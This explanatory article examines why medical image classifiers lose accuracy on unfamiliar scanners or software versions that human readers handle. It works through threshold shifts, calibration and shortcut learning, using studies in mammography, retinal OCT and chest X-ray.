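# Why medical image classifiers fail on unfamiliar scanners that human readers handle

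## How a medical image is made and how a classifier turns it into a decision

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a mammogram or a scan of the retina, and decides whether it shows signs of a disease. Developers use machine learning to build classifiers from large collections of past images with known diagnoses. Hospitals can use them to put urgent cases first in the queue, or as a second reader in cancer screening. Their accuracy can depend on the camera or scanner that made the image, including its settings and image-processing software. A classifier that works well on one manufacturer's machines may miss disease or raise far too many false alarms on another's, while clinicians often read images from both about equally well.

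If a patient has a brain scan on two MRI machines, the pixel values differ even though the brain is the same, and a classifier receives only the pixel values. (Magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI, builds a picture from radio signals that tissue gives off in a strong magnetic field.) Earlier studies had found, in some cases, that the same person's measurements varied between scanners about as much as measurements vary between people. Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) therefore scanned 20 healthy volunteers on six scanners each for *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*. All the scanners had a field strength of 3 tesla (T), and the team matched the scanning protocols as closely as the machines of three manufacturers allowed. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the relationship between anatomy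 and image in symbols: the anatomy Z gives rise to the image X, which is an imperfect measurement of Z that may change with the device.

### From the body to the file

In mammography, the metal of the X-ray tube's anode, the filter in front of it and the voltage determine the energies of the X-rays. These energies determine the contrast between fat, gland and tumour. A lower dose makes the image noisier because it uses fewer X-rays. Some manufacturers use detectors with caesium iodide, which turns X-rays into light that a silicon layer then turns into electric charge. Others use selenium, which produces the charge directly. Selenium absorbs X-rays less efficiently but gives a sharper image, according to *Image quality is resilient against tube voltage variations in post-mortem skeletal radiography*.

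Gennaro, Del Genio and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom-based analysis of variations in automatic exposure control across three mammography systems*, measured how much raw images from two manufacturers' machines can differ before any image processing. They imaged the same phantom, a stack of acrylic slabs that stands in for a breast, on one GE machine (caesium iodide detector, 100-micrometre pixels) and two Hologic machines (selenium detector, 70-micrometre pixels). A thin aluminium square in the stack gave them something to detect. The contrast-to-noise ratio, which is the difference in brightness between the square and its surroundings divided by the noise, averaged 19.36 on the GE machine and 7.42 on the Hologic machines. The Hologic dose was only about a tenth lower than in GE's standard mode. The raw images therefore differ a great deal, but these figures do not rank the machines for finding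 cancer, because a larger pixel collects more X-rays and so has less noise, but captures less fine detail.

The manufacturer's software then suppresses noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, labels the raw version "for processing" and the finished one "for presentation". *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies design their mammography products for the finished version, largely because clinics rarely keep the raw one. The classifier therefore works on an image that engineers tuned for human readers.

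That tuning varies widely, even between machines from the same manufacturer. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom and found seven models, each with two to seven versions of its workstation software in use. Seven Fujifilm units had five different processing settings between them, and Siemens units ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose. One Fujifilm machine imaged the same phantom twice, five months apart, at nearly the same exposure. Its software and processing settings had changed in between, and the later image had visibly more contrast. The audit did not test how any of these settings affects an AI's scores.

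The last step is storing the image in a file. Pathology scanners in particular produce such large files that they usually compress them, which discards some fine detail. A human reader then looks at the file through viewing software, which changes the image further. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* includes an example of one image that appears brighter in one viewer than in another. A classifier normally reads the file directly, so viewing software doesn't affect its input.

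Optical coherence tomography (OCT), the main technique for examining the layers of the retina, forms images differently. *Reproducibility of Retinal Nerve Fiber Layer Measurements with Manual and Automated Centration* compares it to ultrasound, with infrared light in place of sound. The device measures light coming back from different depths along one thin column of tissue, then sets many columns side by side to form a cross-section, called a B-scan. Interference between the light waves leaves a grainy pattern, called speckle, in every scan. The Spectralis, made by Heidelberg Engineering, usually averages 16 frames for each B-scan, which in principle cuts random noise to a quarter. The Cirrus, made by Zeiss, does not average frames. *Using CycleGANs for effectively reducing image variability across OCT devices* (Seeböck, Romo-Bucheli and colleagues, 2019) shows scans of one patient from both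 machines, taken at about the same time and place on the retina, that differ visibly in brightness and noise. The Cirrus also images the same block of retina in 128 cross-sections, compared with 49 for the Spectralis.

How much such a setting matters can depend on the patient. In *Impact of B-Scan Averaging on Spectralis Optical Coherence Tomography Image Quality*, Podkowinski, Sharian Varnousfaderani and colleagues (2017) scanned 13 eyes before and after cataract surgery. Image quality kept rising up to 96 averaged frames before surgery but levelled off at 16 afterwards.

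For MRI the difficulty is more basic, since brightness in an ordinary scan has no fixed physical unit. It depends on the magnet, the coil that receives the signal and the timing of the radio pulses. Coils also pick up some regions better than others. *Multi-site harmonization of 7 tesla MRI neuroimaging protocols* shows that this made one vendor's standard method lose contrast in parts of the brain at 7 T. The field of view and the pixel grid change too. In *Automated segmentation of cerebral deep gray matter from MRI scans*, the same patients had scans on a 1.5 T GE machine and a 3 T Siemens machine. The pixel sizes work out to about 0.94 mm and 1.0 mm, so a structure of a given size covers more pixels on the GE machine.

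Whole-slide scanners, which photograph stained tissue through a microscope, differ most obviously in colour. Each vendor has a private colour calibration, and *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* reports differences even between models from the same company. In *Standardizing HER2 immunohistochemistry assessment*, calibration against a colour chart reduced the average colour difference between two scanners, for one type of stain, to a level that only an expert would notice, but one scanner's images remained sharper and had more contrast. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*, which describes the colour and noise of three scanners, remarks that such differences generally don't matter to pathologists, but does not test this.

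### From the file to a score, and from the score to a decision

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which use millions of adjustable weights to calculate a number from an image's pixel values. During training, the developer supplies images with labels (cancer or no cancer, ideally from a biopsy). A formula called the loss measures how far each output is from its label. If p is the network's output for the probability of cancer, the usual loss for a cancer image is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. For a healthy image, it is −log(1 − p). An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. This process favors any cue that lowers the loss, including shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but have no medical connection with the disease.

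A commercial example is Insight MMG, a mammography product from Lunit. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* reports that its developers trained it on 170,230 mammograms from South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom, taken on Siemens, Hologic and GE equipment. The product gives each of the four standard views a score from 0 to 100. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. That study used a threshold of 10, which had caught 90% of the cancers in a set of images reserved for tuning. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used the same product with a threshold of 40, because that value matched the specificity of the average radiologist. People choose a threshold based on which errors they will tolerate, using images from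 particular devices.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels negative. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Screening programmes also track the recall rate, the share of screened people they call back for further tests. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for ordinary reading by two radiologists in a Swiss programme. Of 22,673 examinations, 3.1% led to a recall, and the programme found 115 cancers, or 5.07 per 1,000. Because nearly everyone in screening is healthy, the recall rate depends mostly on specificity.

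The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whatever threshold is chosen.

Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 patients a 20% chance of cancer, about 20 of them have it. A classifier can lose its calibration on a new device even if its AUC doesn't change. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested a mammography network on images from a scanner absent from its training data. The network kept its AUC, but its expected calibration error, the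 average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, rose from 0.13 to 0.29.

### What can change besides the device

A new hospital usually has different patients as well as different machines. Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data that a classifier learned from and the data that it meets in use, and Castro and colleagues separate its sources with the symbols above, adding Y for the diagnosis:

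- In acquisition shift the patients and their diseases stay the same, and the step from anatomy to image, P(X|Z), changes. A new scanner or a software update can do this.
- In population shift the anatomy itself, P(Z), changes, for example because the clinic serves older people.
- In prevalence shift the share of people with the disease, P(Y), changes.

They also consider cases where a disease looks different in another population or experts label images by different rules. In one of their examples, a team develops a brain-tumour program on 3 T research scans of mostly older patients, and a clinic then uses it with 1.5 T scanners on people of other ages. Both the scanner and the patients' ages have changed, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that the scanner caused it.

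### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's scores for healthy women follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its scores for women with cancer follow N(2,1). The developer sets the threshold at 1.645. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, specificity is Φ(1.645), or 95%. Sensitivity is the share of N(2,1) above 1.645, which is Φ(0.355), or about 64%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy woman. The difference between their scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92.

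Suppose the clinic now installs a new device that adds 0.5 to every score. A device that produces sharper images could do this. If the network responds to small bright specks, because calcium deposits in some cancers look like that, sharper images may raise its response in both healthy and diseased breasts. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a software update that sharpened the images, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed immediately. In our example, specificity falls to Φ(1.145), about 87%, and sensitivity rises to Φ(0.855), about 80%. The AUC does not change, because adding 0.5 to every score leaves the differences between diseased and healthy scores the same.

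The table applies this to 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer (a prevalence of 0.8%). It also includes one device that subtracts 0.5 from the scores and another that weakens the sign of cancer itself, so that scores for women with cancer follow N(1,1).

| Device | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUC | Recall rate | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 64% | 0.92 | 5.5% | 51 | about 500 |
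| Adds 0.5 | 87% | 80% | 0.92 | 13% | 64 | about 1,250 |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 98% | 44% | 0.92 | 1.9% | 35 | about 160 |
| Weakens the cue | 95% | 26% | 0.76 | 5.2% | 21 | about 500 |

With the added 0.5, the clinic finds 13 more cancers and calls back about 750 more healthy women. Staff would quickly notice the extra recalls. An increase this large is realistic, since Mackenzie and colleagues cite a software upgrade after which an AI recalled about four times as many cases. A device that subtracts 0.5 is easier to miss because recalls drop, which may look like an improvement, while the number of undetected cancers rises from 29 to 45.

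In both cases, the threshold is displaced. The classifier still ranks patients as well as before, and moving the threshold by 0.5 in the right direction restores every figure in the first row. Real devices can come close to this pattern. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* reports AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92 for examinations from two manufacturers, but at the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% for one and 81.8% for the other.

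A clinic has to know why the scores changed before it moves the threshold. A recall rate of 13% would also arise on the original device, with no fault, if the prevalence were about 14%. That prevalence is implausible in breast screening, but a hospital department could see such a rise if its referral pattern changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes the general point that altered images and altered prevalence can change a model's outputs in similar ways, and that a correction for one fails when the other is the cause.

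The last row of the table shows a different fault, lost discrimination, in which the device has destroyed part of the cue, perhaps because noise hides the calcium specks. The recall rate hardly changes, so a clinic that monitors only recalls would miss the drop in sensitivity from 64% to 26%. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 restores sensitivity to 64%, but specificity falls to 74% and the clinic recalls about a quarter of all women. No threshold recovers the original performance, because the two groups' scores now overlap more.

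*Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) found large losses of discrimination in classifiers for dense breast tissue. A network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images, which is barely better than chance. The machines imaged different women, so differences between patients may account for some of the drop, but they can't easily explain one this large.

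The two faults can also occur together. Suppose the new device adds 0.5 to the score on average, but the amount varies from woman to woman with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of disease. This variation adds noise to the score and lowers the AUC from 0.92 to Φ(1), about 0.84. Resetting the threshold then recovers only part of the lost performance. Blum and colleagues found something similar when they ran a commercial AI on images from a Philips machine. With a threshold common to three devices, its sensitivity on the Philips images was 65.7%. A separate threshold for that machine raised the sensitivity to 77.1%, compared with 87.8% and 90.5% on the other two devices when each had its own threshold. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for the 77.1% is wide, from 59.9% to 89.6%.

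## AI and human readers compared when the device changes

Blum and colleagues tested their commercial AI on Swiss mammograms that two radiologists had already read, so the AI and human readers can be compared on each machine. On Philips images, the screening programme found 33 of the 35 cancers, six more than the AI flagged even with a threshold set for that machine. On the other two machines, the AI and the radiologists found about the same number of cancers.

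| Machine | Cancers | Found by radiologists | Flagged by AI (own threshold) | Specificity, radiologists | Specificity, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 62 (84%) | 65 (88%) | 97.6% | 87.6% |
| Philips | 35 | 33 (94%) | 27 (77%) | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| GE | 21 | 20 (95%) | 19 (90%) | 97.6% | 83.1% |

The AI gave Philips images a median score of 3 out of 100, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. Among the cancers that the programme detected, the median was 28 on Philips and about 75 on the other two. The Philips scores were still about ten points lower after the team adjusted for the women's age, breast density and screening history. An executive at iCAD, which makes the product, told the researchers that the company had trained it mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images. The radiologists had years of experience, and radiologists in such a programme typically read images from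 several machines.

The comparison favours the radiologists in two ways. Two radiologists read each mammogram and a conference settled the suspicious cases, whereas the AI worked alone. The study also counted only the cancers that the programme found and 15 more that came to light within a year, so if the AI flagged a tumour that surfaced two years later, that counted as a false alarm. But both advantages apply on all three machines, so they don't explain why the AI did worse than the radiologists on one of them.

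Few studies compare AI and human readers on more than one device. Ideally, both would see the same patients on both devices, with the same extra information and the same previous experience of each device. Every available comparison misses at least one of these conditions, which affects how much of the difference we can attribute to the device.

### A retinal scanner absent from the training data

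The largest reported difference comes from eye care. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It takes an OCT scan of the macula, the central part of the retina, and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. The urgent category covers abnormal blood vessels growing beneath the retina, which can quickly destroy sight.

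The system works in two stages. A segmentation network first assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, such as healthy retina, fluid inside the retina, or a gap caused by a blink. It learned from slices that ophthalmologists had labeled by hand, a few from each of 877 Topcon scans. A second network then receives only the resulting map of classes and calculates a probability for each recommendation. It learned from the maps of 14,884 Topcon scans with known diagnoses. The team trained five copies of each network from different random starting weights, so each scan produces five maps and 25 sets of probabilities, which the system averages.

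The split was meant to confine the effects of scanner differences to the first stage. Brightness, noise and contrast differ between scanners, but a correct map of tissue and fluid should look much the same whichever scanner was used. A hospital with a new scanner would have to retrain only the segmentation network.

The system's recommendation was wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned with Topcon machines, judged against their later clinical records. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. The team then tested the unchanged system on Heidelberg Spectralis scans of 116 other patients, and it was wrong for 54 of them (46.6%). That was still better than recommending routine referral for everyone, which would have been wrong for 81. Five retina specialists each made two to four errors on the same 116 patients (1.7% to 3.4%).

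Spectralis images have higher contrast than Topcon images and show the choroid, the layer of blood vessels beneath the retina, more clearly. The segmentation network labelled some of this newly visible structure as additional layers of retina, so the second network had to base its recommendation on anatomy that the patient did not have. The segmentation network's five copies also produced very different maps of the same Spectralis scan, whereas on Topcon scans they agreed wherever the image was clear. De Fauw and colleagues note that the better definition has benefits for diagnosis, so the change that caused the network's errors should help a clinician.

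Besides the scan, the specialists saw a photograph of the retina, the patient's age, a short clinical note and sometimes a measure of visual acuity, none of which the system had. This information improved their decisions on the Topcon patients, but even without it the two best specialists had an error rate of only about 7% on those patients. The extra information could explain the whole difference between the specialists and the system only if specialists with just the scan would be wrong about nearly half of the Spectralis patients.

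A more serious objection is that the five specialists had almost certainly read many Spectralis scans, while the network had been trained on none. The Spectralis was the second most common OCT machine at Moorfields for these examinations, and all five were consultants there with at least ten years' experience. The result therefore doesn't show how the specialists would have done on a machine that was new to them.

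The paper gives some reason to think that the specialists read scans from both machines about equally well. Four of the five had also read the Topcon scans with the same extra material. None of them had an error rate significantly below the system's 5.5% on those scans, so by the paper's significance limits each had an error rate of at least 3.9%. On the Spectralis scans, none exceeded 3.4%. The Spectralis patients were about five years younger on average and may have been easier to diagnose, but these results don't suggest that the specialists did worse because of the second device.

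To repair the system, ophthalmologists segmented slices from 152 Spectralis scans, and the team retrained the first stage on scans from both machines. The error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116), level with the least accurate of the five specialists. The team left the second stage unchanged, so it applied what it had learned about disease from Topcon patients to the Spectralis patients. The team also redesigned the segmentation network so that scans from each device first pass through a few layers specific to that device, and it used another 112 Spectralis scans with known outcomes to choose the settings. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the new data and the new design. With so few patients, the true error rate after the repair could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 9%.

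In a smaller test on another unfamiliar machine, the Zeiss Cirrus, the original system made fewer errors. It was wrong on 16.4% of 61 scans, and retraining with just six segmented Cirrus scans reduced this to 9.8%. The team had chosen the Spectralis for the main test partly because its images differed so much from Topcon's, so the 46.6% error rate describes a deliberately hard case. No specialists read the Cirrus scans for comparison.

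Most medical classifiers also lack the intermediate map. De Fauw and colleagues trained a single network that went straight from scan to recommendation, and it matched the two-stage system's 5.5% error rate on Topcon scans. They did not report its performance on Spectralis scans, so we can't tell from the study whether an ordinary classifier would have done better or worse than the two-stage system on them.

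### A software upgrade and a newer mammography machine

A clinic can also have problems with an AI without replacing its machines. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) studied the breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland, which used five machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. They ran Mia, a commercial AI made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1.

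Even before any upgrade, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold the company had specified in advance, 0.1117, while the service recalled 5.0%. The company had trained Mia on images from Hologic and three other manufacturers, but its calibration for Hologic machines used an older model, the Lorad Selenia. The company used part of the Grampian data to set a new threshold of 0.2938.

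A second problem appeared at that threshold. The monthly recall rate on each of four machines jumped at a particular date and stayed high, although nobody had changed the AI. The researchers found from the images' metadata that the jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's monthly recall rate at threshold 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
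| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% (328 of 384) | 87.9% (58 of 66) |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Threshold later set for this version | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The timing is good evidence that the software was the cause. One machine was upgraded around September 2016 and the other three between February and May 2019, according to estimated dates in the analysis code. A change in the women attending, or in how staff positioned them, would be unlikely to coincide with four separate upgrades. The first readers, drawn from a pool of 11 people, saw the same images and recalled about as many women as before. Their monthly recall range widened slightly after the upgrade, but the extreme months had only 282 and 164 examinations, few enough for the results to vary by chance.

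The recall rates and specificity are firmer evidence of the readers' steadiness than the sensitivity, because the sensitivity figures cover only cancers that routine screening found. If the new software had hidden some tumours from every reader, those tumours would be missing from the calculation and the sensitivity would look unchanged. The service found 384 cancers in 45,660 examinations with version 1.7 (8.4 per 1,000) and 66 in 10,256 with version 1.8 (6.4 per 1,000). That difference is about as large as chance would plausibly produce. Most of the later examinations must also have come from the machine upgraded in 2016, which may have served different women. De Vries and colleagues are probably right to conclude that the upgrade did not harm the readers' performance, but the study can't rule out a modest loss.

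Mia's AUC was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 0.96) across both software versions combined. A uniform rise in scores would have left the AUC unchanged, but it is uncertain whether the AUC held steady, because about four fifths of the examinations predate the upgrade and the paper gives no separate AUC for each version.

The machine upgraded in 2016 provides an indirect check because it ran version 1.8 for most of the study. With the version-specific thresholds, the AI recalled 12.9% of the women examined on that machine and caught 26 of 31 cancers (84%). On the three other machines with enough cancers to compare, it recalled 12% to 14% and caught 91% to 94%. With only 31 cancers, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The results fit a shifted threshold, perhaps with some loss of discrimination.

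Even with reset thresholds, the AI recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader (13.0% versus 5.4%) on the examinations that the company had not used for calibration. The accepted recall rate in the UK, after double reading and arbitration, is below 9%. The AI would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening found, and the first reader had flagged 261.

A different company's AI had similar trouble with the same two Hologic models. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on past examinations of 115,973 women from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. Overall, the AI found more cancers than the first reader, with a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%. Both figures look low because the study also counted cancers found up to 39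 months later. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. Its performance was much the same on Hologic, Siemens and GE machines.

Within the Hologic group, however, the AI recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women examined on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 examined on the Lorad Selenia. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. Different women were examined on each type of machine, so the difference could have other causes, but the Grampian results make the device a likely cause. A clinic could not have predicted either problem from the manufacturer's name, since both companies had already used Hologic images.

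The Google team then ran the system live at 12 sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024, where it analysed 9,266 examinations without influencing patients' care. The team had chosen a threshold for each of the two screening services using images taken around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers.

The team had intended the AI's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of the first reader's, so it raised the thresholds. In the following weeks, the AI recalled 6.7% of women at one service, two points more than the first reader. At the other, it still recalled 10%, more than five points above the first reader. The AUC, calculated separately for each breast and judged by cancers found at screening, was 0.98 for both the live phase and the older examinations. The AI therefore still ranked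 cases as well as before, although its original thresholds no longer produced the intended recall rate.

Kelly and colleagues write that the shift affected human readers as well as the AI. Readers became more specific, especially at one service, meaning that they recalled fewer healthy women, while the AI became less specific. They also report a gap of eight years between the two sets of images, long enough for staff, habits and patients to change along with the machines. They attribute the shift to the arrival of the Selenia Dimensions, the readers' behaviour and the mix of cases. The live phase shows that an old threshold can fail in a new setting, but not how much of the failure came from the device. The readers' figures don't isolate the effect of the newer images either.

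### Equipment affects human readers too

Settings vary between examinations even in a single hospital system, and *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined how this variation affects AI and radiologists. The team, led by William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, used 28,278 mammograms taken between 2010 and 2019, of which 324 led to a diagnosis of breast cancer within a year. The AI combined the 11 best models from the DREAM Challenge, a public competition in mammography AI.

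The team recorded the machine version, compression paddle size, tube voltage, X-ray exposure delivered, relative exposure, force on the breast and breast thickness. It estimated how each was associated with sensitivity and specificity, separately for the AI and the radiologists, after adjusting for several clinical factors.

In the mammography study, image acquisition settings affected both the AI and the radiologists, with the largest associations reaching 10% for sensitivity and 5% for specificity. Each standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with 4.5% lower specificity for the AI but had no detectable effect on the radiologists' specificity. Each standard deviation increase in compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3% but had no detectable effect on the AI's. Higher tube voltage slightly raised specificity for both and hardly changed sensitivity, according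 to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, a news report on the study.

In the same report, the radiologists' overall specificity was 88.7% and the AI's was 76.9%. At those rates, the radiologists would raise about 113 false alarms among 1,000 healthy women, and the AI about 231. Raising exposure by one standard deviation would add roughly 45 to the AI's total, and raising compression by one standard deviation would add 13 to the radiologists'. Higher exposure therefore lowered the AI's specificity more than higher compression lowered the radiologists'.

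These are associations in routine images, and some may have more to do with the breast than with the machine. Mammography machines usually set the exposure automatically and use more X-rays for thick or dense breasts, which are also harder to read. Adjusting for clinical factors may not have fully removed this confounding. The study also followed ordinary variation within one health system, a much smaller change than moving to an unfamiliar scanner. Within that range, the AI and human readers had different weaknesses.

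The Swiss programme gives another hint that the machine affects how well radiologists read. They found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations on the Philips machine, 5.3 on the Siemens and 3.9 on the GE. Their sensitivity was lowest on the Siemens, which made about half of the images but had been used for 12 of the 15 cancers that came to light within a year of screening. Blum and colleagues had no clear explanation, since the programme standardised the setting and the approach to reading, but they suggest that detector design, dose or image quality may have contributed. The numbers are small, so chance could account for much of the variation. If it is real, the radiologists and the AI did worst on different machines. The AI flagged slightly more cancers than the radiologists found on their weakest machine, and they did very well on the machine where the AI was weakest.

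Human readers also benefit from the tests that screening programmes run on mammography machines. These tests measure noise, contrast and sharpness, and are meant to ensure that a radiologist can distinguish disease from its background. A machine on which readers would often fail should not pass. All five Grampian machines met the NHS standards, but Mia still recalled nearly half of the women at its original threshold. Human readers may therefore appear robust partly because programmes choose and maintain equipment to suit them.

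### How large and how general the difference is

In these studies, changing the device had little effect on human readers' results, while its effect on the AI systems ranged from almost no loss in performance to an error rate more than eight times as high. An average across the studies would mean little, because the loss depends on the combination of AI and device. The Moorfields system's performance fell much less on the Cirrus than on the Spectralis. Google's AI performed about equally well across three manufacturers, but its performance differed between two models from one of them. A clinic that wants to know its own risk therefore has to test the AI it plans to use on its own devices.

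The published figures probably exaggerate the effect of a typical equipment change. The Moorfields team deliberately chose a very different scanner. In Grampian, a jump in recalls prompted the search for its cause, and the researchers would have had much less to report if the upgrade had shown no visible effect.

Some of the gap in recall rates between AI and human readers also has nothing to do with a change of device. Before the Grampian software upgrade, the AI already recalled about twice as many women as the first reader, and afterwards it recalled about six times as many. The upgrade explains the increase from two to six times, but anyone comparing them only after the upgrade would have attributed the whole gap to the new software. The gap in London may not be entirely due to the device either, since the AI recalled more women than the first readers even after the team had reset the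 thresholds.

Local adjustment removed much of the device-related failure. The two mammography products in Britain mostly needed a new threshold. But on the Philips machine in Switzerland, the AI remained well behind the radiologists even with a new threshold, and for the Spectralis at Moorfields, De Fauw and colleagues retrained and partly redesigned their network. A large initial failure does not have to be permanent, although how well such repairs work in general is a separate question.

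Researchers have mostly not tested how human readers cope with a device that is new to them. The Moorfields specialists knew the Spectralis, and nothing indicates that the Philips machine was new to the Swiss radiologists. The Grampian upgrade comes closest to such a test, because the readers there presumably had little or no experience of version 1.8 when it arrived. Their recall rate stayed within a few points of its earlier range. But the upgrade was a modest change to a familiar machine, and monthly figures would not reveal a few days of hesitation while readers got used to the new images. Readers can also adjust their standards as they work, which the AI products in these studies did not do.

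Apart from the eye study, the evidence also comes entirely from breast screening, where cancer is rare and a small drop in specificity produces many extra recalls. None of these studies compares AI with human readers across brain scanners or pathology slide scanners, whose images can differ just as visibly. A decisive experiment would scan the same patients on two devices and give the AI and the readers only the images. It would also need readers who had never worked with one of the devices, because otherwise the comparison couldn't separate human ability from practice.

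## Tests of classifiers at other hospitals and on updated equipment

Most evidence about unfamiliar equipment comes from studies without human readers. In external validation, researchers run a finished classifier on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. This shows fairly directly whether the classifier would have worked there, but it is much weaker evidence of why a classifier failed, because patients, disease rates and labelling rules usually change along with the scanner.

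A classifier's performance can drop at a new hospital even if the scanner has no effect. Suppose its specificity is 95% in people under 60 and 85% in older people on every scanner. Its overall specificity will be 93% at a hospital where 80% of the healthy patients are under 60, and 87% at one where 20% are. If the first hospital uses GE scanners and the second uses Siemens, the six-point drop looks like a scanner effect.

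### Early studies of chest and hip X-rays

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to train and test networks that detect pneumonia. They trained each network on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested it on new patients from those two hospitals and on images from Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

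| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network's score was 0.085 lower on NIH images than on its own hospital's, but a network trained at NIH scored only 0.033 higher than it on those same NIH images. Much of the loss therefore came from the NIH images being harder to classify or their labels being less reliable. The NIH network's score fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 below that of the network trained there. Comparing networks on the same test images removes differences in difficulty, which the usual comparison of internal and external results does not. The Indiana results are too imprecise to add much, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

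The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test sets, well above its AUC at either hospital alone. The pooled AUC was higher because the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images, so a network that recognises the hospital can rank most pairs of sick and healthy patients correctly without detecting pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

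A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right helped, but they weren't necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in acquisition, image processing or file compression may have left traces across the whole image.

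They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged networks to use such traces. Each dataset had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same mixture but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 on that mixture. The hospitals, and so the range of machines, were the same in both cases, so the link between hospital and disease probably caused the differences. However, the confidence intervals for the two Indiana results overlap, so it is less certain that the link harmed performance in Indiana than that it inflated the results at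 the original hospitals.

The same thing can happen within one hospital. A network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The team later discovered that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm, and that the archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A pneumonia classifier could therefore gain accuracy by recognising the machine, and it would lose that advantage if the departments exchanged machines.

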